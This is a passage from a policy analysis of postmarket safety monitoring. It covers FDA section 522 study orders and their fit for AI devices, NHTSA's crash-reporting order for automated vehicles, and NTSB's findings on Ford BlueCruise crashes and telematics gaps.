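Timing probably explains part of the difference. FDA recommends that a company seeking approval develop its study while the agency is still reviewing the device. A section 522 order usually reaches a company that is already selling the device and would rather not study it. Recruitment is difficult for both kinds of study because patients can get the device without taking part and doctors have to do extra paperwork.

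Later figures for post-approval studies are better but still show long waits. *Conflicting interpretations and FDA reputation*, a study of breast-implant regulation, reports that manufacturers had completed 47% of the 792 post-approval device studies ordered between 1991 and 2021. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* followed 28 devices approved in 2010 and 2011. By January 2020, their manufacturers had completed 25 of the 33 studies FDA required. Across all postmarket studies of these devices, including voluntary ones, the median time from start to published final results was 5.1 years.

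Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that devices with a required post-approval study are also more likely to face a serious recall. FDA probably asks for more evidence about the devices that worry it most, and a study may uncover the defect that leads to the recall, so the finding doesn't mean that the studies are useless or that they cause recalls.

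### Why so few ordered studies finish

Section 522 orders have mostly covered two groups of implants. In May 2011, FDA ordered studies of metal-on-metal hip implants after reports that metal particles were damaging bone and tissue. In January 2012, it ordered studies of surgical mesh for pelvic disorders because the mesh had caused severe pain in some patients. GAO counted 176 orthopaedic studies ordered in 2011 and 109 mesh studies ordered on a single day in 2012.

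The 2% completion rate makes the programme look worse than it was. FDA had let manufacturers merge 108 of the 344 inactive studies into 13 others, for example when one company had separate orders for several models of the same hip implant. Another 12 ended because public data were already enough to answer the question. FDA terminated 95 as no longer relevant, for instance because the manufacturer had changed what the device was for. The remaining 129 were inactive for other reasons, such as the manufacturer no longer selling the device. Leaving out the merged studies raises the completion rate only to 8 out of 284, or just under 3%.

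Many of the orders were also only about three years old when GAO reviewed them, so a three-year study would barely have had time to finish. But little had changed two years later. Iwaishi and Iwasaki found that by April 2017 manufacturers had completed 15 of 394 studies, and only one had led FDA to recommend a label change.

They concluded that the orders had removed many of the devices from the market. If a company stops selling a risky implant rather than study it, the order may protect future patients, but it does little for existing patients, who still need to know how often the implant fails and when to have it removed. Some products might have disappeared anyway because of lawsuits or falling sales, and the completion figures can't distinguish these from products withdrawn because of the orders.

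A lawyer who works with device companies wrote in a 2024 analysis for the law firm Epstein Becker Green that section 522 orders had "fallen into disuse". The analysis also found that FDA's database lacked basic information, including when each study had ended and how many patients it had enrolled. Without enrollment numbers, outsiders could not tell whether a completed study had been large enough to answer its question.

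The programme remains small and slow. In April 2026, FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 22 active orders, including one for a breast-implant removal device whose maker FDA had marked as noncompliant. By June, that order had left the active list, and FDA marked 12 of the remaining 21 as delayed. The oldest two, for jaw-joint implants, dated from February 2011. These delays suggest that an AI regulator with similar powers would find it much easier to order a study than to get the results.

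### Which AI products count as devices

FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Whether a product is legally a device depends on whether it is intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software intended to detect tumours in scans is therefore a device, while a general-purpose chatbot usually is not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

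A second rule excludes much of what remains. Since 2016, the Act has not covered software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA also has a policy of not regulating low-risk general-wellness products. A chatbot that helps people sleep better or cope with everyday stress can therefore stay outside FDA's control. If its maker sold the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, it would probably be a device.

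Companies can therefore influence whether FDA regulates them by choosing what to claim. FDA may look beyond the label to advertising and other evidence of intent, but a companion app that promises only friendship provides little evidence of a medical purpose. A risk of self-harm doesn't by itself bring the app under Section 522, which covers products whose failure could have serious health consequences only if they are already class II or III devices.

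Device makers may also build their products on another company's model. Section 522 puts the duty on the device's manufacturer, which the regulations define by activities such as making, assembling or processing devices. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model would probably not receive the order. The device maker would have to obtain any data it needed from the developer by contract.

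The database has no category for AI, so whether any AI device has received an order depends on what counts as AI. Four of the 21 active orders in June 2026 concerned software that automates insulin dosing: Insulet's SmartAdjust, Tandem's Control-IQ, Beta Bionics' iLet and the DEKA Loop. These programs adjust doses in response to glucose readings, and some people would call them AI while others would call them conventional control algorithms. None of the 21 orders concerned a chatbot or software that reads medical images. Even if all four dosing programs counted as AI, they would amount to about 0.25% of the number of authorised AI devices.

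### FDA's consultations on monitoring AI

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It observed that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how the devices will perform as clinical conditions change. A model's accuracy can fall with different patients, new equipment or revised medical guidelines, a problem known as drift.

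FDA asked basic questions about which measures people used and over what period, where the data came from, and what size or kind of change should prompt a closer look. Practitioners at NIST's workshops had just described a lack of trusted standards for these choices. FDA could in principle order a study of an eligible AI device without settling those choices for the whole field.

The request closed on 1 December 2025 and stated that it proposed no change in policy. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which sought views on postmarket monitoring and other topics. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also urged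 FDA not to apply the framework to software outside the legal definition of a device, which would leave the regulatory status of most chatbots unchanged.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that FDA has since made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Guidance can explain how the agency interprets its existing powers, but it can't bind manufacturers or extend those powers to other products. In December, Yesil reported that FDA had also contracted for a system to monitor AI devices after release, apparently with ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. Such a system might detect drift across many hospitals and help FDA identify the surveillance questions it needs before it can issue orders.

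### Would the timetable suit AI?

Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression and updates it every month. If a study started at the 15-month deadline, the company would have updated the chatbot 15 times since the version that worried FDA. Another 36 versions could appear during a full-length study. If the researchers collected 826 observations, as in Fujifilm's plan, and spread them evenly over those 36 versions, each version would have about 23. By the 3/n rule, a version with no observed harms could still have a true harm rate as high as 13%. Combining the versions would give a more precise figure, but that average might not describe the version in use at the end.

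But these periods are maximums, so FDA could approve a plan that started within weeks and lasted three months. The eight completed studies in GAO's review took an average of 29 months from order to closure, and the quickest took just under a year. Under its guidance, FDA also accepts analyses of existing data, such as electronic health records, and the 36-month limit applies only to prospective surveillance. If a chatbot company had kept its logs and recorded which version produced each reply, researchers could measure harmful replies without enrolling anyone, though they could not measure the injuries that followed.

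The orders for dosing software suggest that studies of digital products can still be slow. These systems generate glucose and dosing data as patients use them, but in June 2026 FDA listed two of the four studies as delayed. The order for SmartAdjust was by then three and a half years old. FDA also listed a delay for Canary Medical's knee implant, which contains a processor that reports data from inside the body. Even when a device collects data automatically, someone still has to agree the study plan, enrol patients and keep track of them.

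Frequent software updates could also delay a study. A manufacturer needs FDA's written approval before it changes a study plan in a way that affects the nature or validity of the data. An update that altered what the software logs, or removed the feature under study, could require such a change. To avoid these delays, the plan would have to allow for routine updates from the start, perhaps by keeping the measured outcome and the unit of use the same across software versions.

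A slow study can still be useful if the risk carries over from one version to the next. The duodenoscope results helped hospitals choose between older and newer models even as the older ones were leaving the market. For AI, a finding that long conversations raise the risk of self-harm might remain true after several updates, whereas a harm rate for one version could soon be out of date.

A retired AI model is harder to study than a discontinued implant. The implant stays in the patient, so researchers can keep watching for failures, but once a company switches off a hosted model, there is no further use to observe. Researchers could follow up with former users, but they would need the old logs to know what the model had told those users, and section 522 does not require a company to keep such logs before it receives an order.

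## What does the US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles require, and what does it leave out?

Section 522 lets FDA order a study of a single device, but the first results can take years. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gets information on automated vehicles much faster. Since 2021, its Standing General Order 2021-01 has required companies to report individual crashes, usually within days or weeks of learning about them. The order has produced thousands of crash reports, but it does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

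### Who must report, and when

Federal vehicle-safety law, at 49 U.S.C. 30166(g)(1)(A), lets NHTSA order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". NHTSA has used this power to create a standing duty to report future crashes.

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy, so a new company has no duty to report until NHTSA adds it. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), names carmakers and robotaxi operators, as well as chip suppliers such as Nvidia and software firms such as Helm AI, because it treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment. A company that supplies only the software may therefore have to report crashes itself. Under section 522, by contrast, the developer of a model inside a medical device would probably have no obligations.

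The order covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Level 2 systems can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Automated driving systems, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, can do all of the driving, at least under some conditions.

A company must report a crash on a public road within five calendar days if someone dies, anyone goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. A crash involving a Level 2 system needs no report if it meets none of the five-day criteria.

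These duties apply if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Without the 30-second margin, a company could avoid reporting a crash if its software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. If each unreported crash were a separate violation, a company that hid 100 crashes would reach the cap in 50 days.

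### The notice trigger

The five days start when a company receives notice of the crash. Under the order, notice includes information from any source and in any form, such as a lawsuit, a news story or a signal from the car. An unverified allegation is enough, so a company can't delay its report until its engineers have confirmed what happened.

The order does not require companies to look for crashes. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than a competitor simply because it learns of more. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets and usually know about a crash at once. The maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may depend on the owner to report the crash, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

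Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests consumer products, called this reliance on notice a significant weakness. It pointed out that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. It suggested that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its vehicles should have to identify and report their crashes.

NHTSA kept the definition of notice. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which responds to public comments on the order, correctly points out that the definition already covers information from any source, not just telemetry. That breadth helps when a company learns of a crash in an unusual way, but it doesn't address Consumer Reports' concern about crashes that the company never learns of, or learns of late, because it hasn't set up its systems to detect them.

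### How the order has changed

NHTSA's original *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) dates from 29 June 2021. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), NHTSA served it on 108 companies and required reports of serious crashes within 24 hours. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed in August and changed nothing of substance. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was the first amendment to narrow the requirements. It gave companies five days instead of one to report crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed or an airbag deployed.

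The 2025 version went further. Its main changes, which NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes, were these:

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Vulnerable road user | Within one day if the crash involved one | Within five days if a vehicle struck one |
| Tow-away as the only trigger | Within five days | Within five days for automated driving; no report for Level 2 |
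| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
| Month with no reportable crash | Report saying so | Nothing |
| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |

NHTSA gave practical reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, but the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about especially serious crashes. Duplicate reports had sometimes confused the agency's staff.

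The other cuts removed information. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* singled out the loss of reports on Level 2 crashes in which a car needs towing but nobody goes to hospital and no airbag deploys. Many of these crashes are presumably severe enough to interest an investigator.

If another car runs into a robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage, the operator usually no longer has to report it. State officials objected to this change. *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argued that a vehicle that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect even if the other driver caused it. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) cited research in which other vehicles rear-ended automated vehicles at five times the national average rate. That could mean automated vehicles brake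 in ways other drivers don't expect. NHTSA replied that reports of minor crashes are less likely to lead to action and that it still receives reports of serious ones.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, wanted further cuts to the order. It argued that a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair on a car covered in sensors. It also asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems, since drivers remain in control of them. NHTSA refused to drop them because the Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

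Each change in the criteria also makes the counts before and after it not directly comparable. The narrower criteria took effect on 16 June 2025, so they may explain some of the fall in incidents per million miles that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for that year, but probably not all of it. For the rate to have stayed at its 2024 level, about 740 more crashes would have had to go unreported in 2025, nearly all in the second half of the year.

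### What reporting costs

In May 2026, NHTSA estimated that an average of 110 companies a year would send it 9,574 responses and spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319 hours under the previous version of the order. Most of the responses would be initial reports, with 3,704 on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on automated driving, and the rest would be updates. Assuming two hours per report, NHTSA put the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company.

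The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this estimate far too low because it counts only the crashes that companies report. To find them, a carmaker has to review every crash it hears about and watch for new details. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under older rules. Spending an hour screening each of 18,000 such cases would nearly double the total burden. Not all of these cases involve vehicles with driver assistance, but the share will grow as more new cars include it.

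The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. NHTSA applied for a fast-track decision in its *Request for Emergency Processing of Information Collection Request* (2021) on 28 June 2021, the day before it issued the order. The budget office granted six months' approval and, in March 2023, three more years. In March 2026, NHTSA sought an "extension" of the approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. By May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had expired.

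### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month and lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative of the crash. Everything else on the form is public unless it could identify a person. A company that wants to withhold part of a narrative has to mark the exact words and justify the claim.

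The narrative, one of the three exceptions, often contains the most useful information. The Virginia Department of Transportation complained that companies fill in other fields with entries such as "other (see narrative)", so redacting the narrative can remove the information for several fields. The published data also omit the exact date and location, so state officials can't match the reports to police records to check whether a company has left out any crashes. Virginia asked for unredacted copies under strict conditions on their use. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving confidential or personal information to third parties, including state governments.

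### Investigations, recalls and the Cruise case

NHTSA designed the order to help it find defects, and reports filed under it have contributed to several investigations. In October 2024, the agency began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports described crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while Full Self-Driving software was running. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Reports also contributed to an investigation of Waymo, whose cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 to update their software. NHTSA also learns of crashes from complaints and news stories, so it might have opened some of these investigations without the order.

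The reports depend on the company's own account of the crash. The clearest failure so far involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

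In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, roughly 1% of the maximum for a related series of violations. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The other consequences were more serious. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly because the state said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

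Late reports are another problem. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports described crashes from months earlier. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to require independent verification of each report. The agency declined because verification would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints.

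### Crash counts without miles

NHTSA warns on its web page that the crash counts are not adjusted for mileage or any other measure of exposure. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA employee's presentation analysing the reports, gives only descriptive statistics and states that it makes no safety claims.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which allows a better comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, divides the crashes Waymo reported under the order by the miles its cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. It then compares the results with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused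 serious injuries or deaths.

Crash counts alone could not have shown this. But the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, so outsiders can check the crash counts against NHTSA's data more easily than they can check the mileage. The 85% figure for serious injuries is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on only a handful of Waymo crashes.

A national total of miles would still be too crude for many comparisons. Suppose a robotaxi has four crashes per million miles on city streets and one per million on freeways. If city streets make up 80% of its miles, its overall rate is 3.4 per million. If the company expands onto freeways and the city share falls to 40%, the rate drops to 2.2, although the car is no safer on either kind of road. A regulator needs mileage by type of road to distinguish safer driving from a change in where the car drives.

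Researchers also have trouble counting comparable crashes, the numerator of a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, used the order's data to compare highly automated vehicles with human drivers. It had to exclude 25% of the unique records because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or no crash occurred. According to IIHS (2026), 78% of the remaining crashes were less severe than those people usually report to the police. That left about one record in six for the comparison.

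IIHS therefore wants fewer minor crashes in the main database, while the state officials want more. Both have good reasons, since researchers comparing robotaxis with human drivers need the kinds of crashes that also appear in police records, and engineers looking for a defect may learn more from a series of minor bumps. NHTSA could serve both groups by collecting minor crashes on a shorter form and marking them clearly. IIHS suggested a streamlined procedure for this.

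### The dispute over mileage

When NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026, several commenters urged it to collect exposure data. IIHS wanted each company to report its whole fleet's mileage every month, by location. The Virginia Department of Transportation asked for monthly mileage and hours of operation by state or smaller area, with separate figures for when the system was on and off. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026), writing as head of the company Robo Shepherd, proposed that NHTSA express every measure as miles per event. Only miles driven with the system engaged would count, grouped by road type and weather.

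Virginia made the strongest practical case because it limited its request to commercial operators of automated driving systems. These operators own their fleets and already track mileage and operating hours. California requires them to report their mileage, and Waymo and Tesla publish national figures. Virginia did not ask for the same data on privately owned cars with driver assistance, since manufacturers may have little data on a car after they sell it.

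Manufacturers have some mileage data even for private cars. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage figures from several manufacturers in a joint project between government and industry. Some figures came from telemetry and others from readings dealers took during visits. Despite these differences, the pooled figures gave results consistent with earlier studies of driver-assistance features. But calculating a crash rate for Level 2 assistance requires the miles driven with the system on, and a dealer's odometer reading shows only the car's total mileage.

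Even with mileage data, NHTSA could not rank companies' Level 2 systems fairly unless it also solved the problem of crashes that manufacturers never hear about. Robotaxi operators learn of most of their crashes, so the missing mileage is the main obstacle to ranking them fairly.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation used the same gap to argue against the order, writing that the data have limited use because they lack "context or normalization based on the number of vehicles or miles traveled". It said it would support a national data repository for automated driving if the repository met certain standards and states and cities were barred from running their own reporting schemes, but it did not ask NHTSA to collect mileage under the order.

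NHTSA refused to add a mileage requirement to the order. It described the order as an early-warning system for examining individual crashes, and said it was "not currently a program designed to support normalized" comparisons. The agency wrote that requiring total fleet mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden, and that the agency could still ask a company for mileage during an investigation.

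The first of these reasons is valid but limited. An agency that looks only for defects can do much of its work without a crash rate. Four crashes in which the same software failed in poor visibility were enough to justify an investigation of Tesla, and NHTSA did not need to know how many miles Tesla's other customers had driven safely.

But if NHTSA relies on later investigations to collect mileage, it will mostly get it from companies it already suspects. A small operator with few crashes but a high crash rate per mile may never attract suspicion, so NHTSA may never investigate it or ask for its mileage.

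The burden of reporting mileage seems small for commercial fleets. NHTSA expects reports from 67 manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems. If each spent two hours a month on a mileage form, they would add 1,608 hours a year in total, about 8% on top of what the order requires now. A detailed breakdown of mileage by road and weather would take longer to set up. The burden could be much greater for Level 2 systems, because some manufacturers would have to start collecting data they do not have.

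### What the law prevents and what NHTSA has chosen

The clause behind the order lets NHTSA require reports and answers to specific questions, and these need not concern crashes. A request for last month's mileage would seem to qualify as either. NHTSA cited no legal obstacle when it rejected the idea of requiring mileage reports, and its claim that it can obtain mileage in an investigation suggests that it sees none. The refusal therefore looks like a choice that the agency could reverse by amending the order, although it would need new approval for the extra paperwork.

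The Cruise settlement shows that such reporting is practical. Besides paying the penalty, Cruise had to tell NHTSA regularly how many vehicles it was operating, how many miles they travelled and whether they had a driver. Because Cruise agreed to these terms, the settlement does not establish what NHTSA could impose on a company that refused.

Subsection (m) of the same section governs NHTSA's older early-warning rules, under which manufacturers file quarterly reports on deaths, injuries and other possible signs of defects. It bars those rules from requiring a manufacturer to keep or submit records of information it does not possess. The clause behind the Standing General Order has no such wording, though a company might argue that courts should read the two provisions together. That argument would be of little help to robotaxi operators because they already have their mileage data.

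The early-warning rules could not replace the order. As NHTSA explained, the death and injury reports they require do not identify vehicles with automated driving or Level 2 assistance, and a manufacturer files one only after someone alleges a defect. Companies that operate automated vehicles but do not make them do not have to report under the early-warning rules.

Some commenters proposed real-time checks by third parties and tamper-proof digital logs. NHTSA answered that new design standards for hardware or software fall outside an incident-reporting framework. Outside this order, NHTSA can still set safety standards for vehicles, but it has to do so through rulemaking, with a published proposal and a chance for the public to comment. Its power to demand reports would be a weak basis for requiring manufacturers to install a new transmitter in every car.

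The clearest legal limit is on publication. NHTSA can't release trade secrets or personal information that companies have given it, even if they would be useful to researchers, but it can still collect that information and use it internally. A company might have trouble showing that its mileage is a trade secret if its competitors already publish theirs.

### What may replace or supplement the order

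The current version of the order lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA can amend or withdraw it without the rulemaking that a regulation requires. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation (reference number RIN 2127-AM63). In May 2026 the agency was still discussing what would happen "if a proposed rule is published". *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter on vehicle policy from the law firm Venable, reported in July that the project was still on the government's list of planned rules.

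NHTSA told commenters that a proposed rule might give them a chance to raise the nature and scope of the order again, which would include mileage. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants formal rulemaking, arguing that a reporting system that will soon cover most new cars should not depend on an order the agency can impose by itself. A regulation would be harder for a future administration to drop, but slower to change as the technology develops.

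On 15 January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that could have given it more detail about how companies operate their automated vehicles. Manufacturers, developers and fleet operators could have applied to join the Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing a fresh evaluation, the comments it had received and progress on its other projects. The programme would have provided data only from companies that chose to take part, and those with poor safety records would have had the least reason to volunteer.

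International rules are moving towards broader reporting. According to separate comments to NHTSA by Consumer Reports (2026), a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would combine prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The periodic reports are the main addition to the US approach, because they would make manufacturers look at patterns across their fleets as well as single crashes.

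UN Regulation 171, which governs driver-assistance systems, covers events in which the system was on within the previous five seconds, compared with 30 under the US order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to adopt the shorter period. NHTSA kept 30 seconds because handing control back to a driver takes time, and the driver may be confused about whether the system is still on. Like the US order, Regulation 171 requires a manufacturer to report only the events it becomes aware of.

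## Why is monitoring equipment hard to add after release, and when should it be required?

The US crash-reporting order and UN Regulation 171 both depend on what a manufacturer finds out, but a manufacturer can receive data from a car for years without learning that the car has crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and can recommend safety changes but can't order them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that Ford learned about late.

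### The BlueCruise crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a highway in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, and both their drivers died. Both Fords were running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Investigators found no record that either Ford or its driver braked or steered just before impact.

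Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford then reported both crashes to NHTSA, which it was required to do only once it knew about them.

Both cars had been sending data to Ford. One telematics programme collected speed, acceleration and whether BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio its data stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and in Philadelphia it captured nothing from the trip. Another programme tracked whether drivers were watching the road, but its data ended 23 seconds before the Philadelphia crash. Ford had not designed these programmes to detect crashes, and they did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car called 911 automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did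 not show whether BlueCruise was on.

The data stored inside the cars also had gaps. The BlueCruise module in San Antonio failed to record the crash, and investigators could not establish why. The one in Philadelphia kept data from only the last two seconds before impact, as Ford had designed it to do. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have confirmed that BlueCruise was on.

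### How manufacturers learn of crashes

Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next highest manufacturer filed 99, Ford filed 35, and nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. NTSB's percentages imply roughly this breakdown by source:

| Source of the manufacturer's knowledge | Tesla | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Telematics | 2,020 | 100 |
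| Anything else | 420 | 330 |
| Total | 2,439 | 430 |

Ford listed telematics as the source for only two of its 35 reports, and according to the description in one of those, the driver told Ford. Drivers or their representatives were the source for another 16. For 11 reports, the database doesn't show how Ford found out.

The other manufacturers sell too many cars with the technology for low sales to explain the gap. One study covered manufacturers that account for 80% of US passenger vehicles, not including Tesla. It found that 54% of their 2023 models could keep themselves centred in a lane, which in practice means they had Level 2 capability. NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

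Telematics doesn't fully explain Tesla's higher count, because its roughly 420 reports from other sources are still more than four times the total from the next highest manufacturer. Tesla owners may use Level 2 assistance for more miles, or Tesla's system may crash more often per mile. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many miles each manufacturer's cars travel with the system on.

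### Why a notice trigger discourages looking

Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes a year. The first receives a signal whenever an airbag deploys and learns of 90 crashes. The second relies on its customers and learns of 15. Both comply fully with the order, but the first has to file six times as many reports, gives NHTSA six times as many leads for a defect investigation, and looks far more dangerous in the public database. Adding an airbag signal would cost the second company money and make its record look worse.

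NTSB found that Ford had built its telematics for other purposes, and did not find that Ford had designed them to avoid reporting. But even without hiding anything, a company with this incentive may be slow to add a signal it has never had.

Companies also have reasons to monitor their products. Crash data help engineers fix faults, and a manufacturer that discovers a defect early can recall fewer cars. But monitoring also creates legal risk. NHTSA audited Tesla for reporting crashes months late, a risk that a company avoids if it never learns of the crashes. A chatbot company that starts screening for self-harm would take on the same kind of risk under a law whose duties begin when the company learns of a problem.

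### What NTSB recommended

In a letter dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to impose three requirements on new passenger vehicles with Level 2 capability. Recommendation H-26-4 calls for better systems to check that drivers are paying attention. H-26-2 would produce more crash reports by making manufacturers install a telematic system that notifies them of crashes that meet the order's criteria. H-26-3 would give investigators more data after a crash by making the cars record whether the Level 2 system was available, whether it was on or had not switched on when requested, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

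None of the three recommendations covers mileage. In 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal crash, NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes and the "vehicle miles operated with such systems enabled". NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026, rating NHTSA's response unacceptable and treating the new recommendations as its replacement. If NHTSA adopted the new ones in full, it would have a better count of crashes but still lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The omission is odd, because Ford's main telematics programme already collects speed and BlueCruise status. Ford could probably use these to estimate miles driven with the system on if it closed the gaps in collection.

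NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA's regulatory decisions have so far gone against what NTSB recommended. In 2025 it dropped a planned consultation on adding Level 2 data to its rules on crash recorders. In May 2026 it kept the order's definition of notice and postponed an upgrade to crash recorders that did not cover automation data anyway. The Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned rules, includes an NHTSA project to identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes, but that project concerns automated driving systems, so it would not cover BlueCruise.

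### Cars already on the road

To require a crash transmitter in every new car, NHTSA would probably have to issue a vehicle safety standard. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires a standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. A rule requiring the car to send a message within a minute of an airbag deploying would be easier to test than one requiring manufacturers to "detect serious crashes", which would be too vague. A standard normally takes effect between 180 days and a year after NHTSA issues it, but the agency can choose another date for good cause.

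Manufacturers often need years to add new equipment. In 2024, NHTSA issued a standard for automatic emergency braking and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that the agency now proposes to move the deadline to September 2031.

Even then, a standard would not reach cars already sold. The ban on selling non-compliant vehicles, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, covers only vehicles built on or after the date the standard takes effect, and it stops applying once the first customer has bought the car. Congress has gone further for trucks and buses. A 1999 provision in NHTSA's *Title 49, United States Code, Chapter 301* allows safety standards for commercial vehicles "subsequent to initial manufacture", but it doesn't mention private cars.

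A recall can cover cars already sold, and some recalls need only a software update, as Waymo's did in 2025. But to use a recall to add crash reporting, NHTSA would have to show that a car has a safety defect because it doesn't report crashes to its manufacturer, which would be difficult when no rule has ever required that function.

Consumer Reports' proposal to tie the reporting duty to technical capability would avoid this problem. The duty would fall on the company, not on the car's design, so it could cover connected cars already on the road. Under that rule, Ford could not have objected that its telematics served other purposes.

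Capability is hard to define. Ford's cars could send data, but the data they sent did not include airbag deployment. A regulator would have to decide whether Ford was "capable" because it could have added that signal, and how much Ford would have to spend to add it. A company could also escape the duty by collecting less data. Few carmakers would give up connected services just to avoid crash reports, but one that had not yet built a particular data feed might decide not to build it. H-26-2 would close that gap for new cars by making the capability compulsory, so the two proposals would work better together than alone.

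### Twenty-five years to fix a recorder rule

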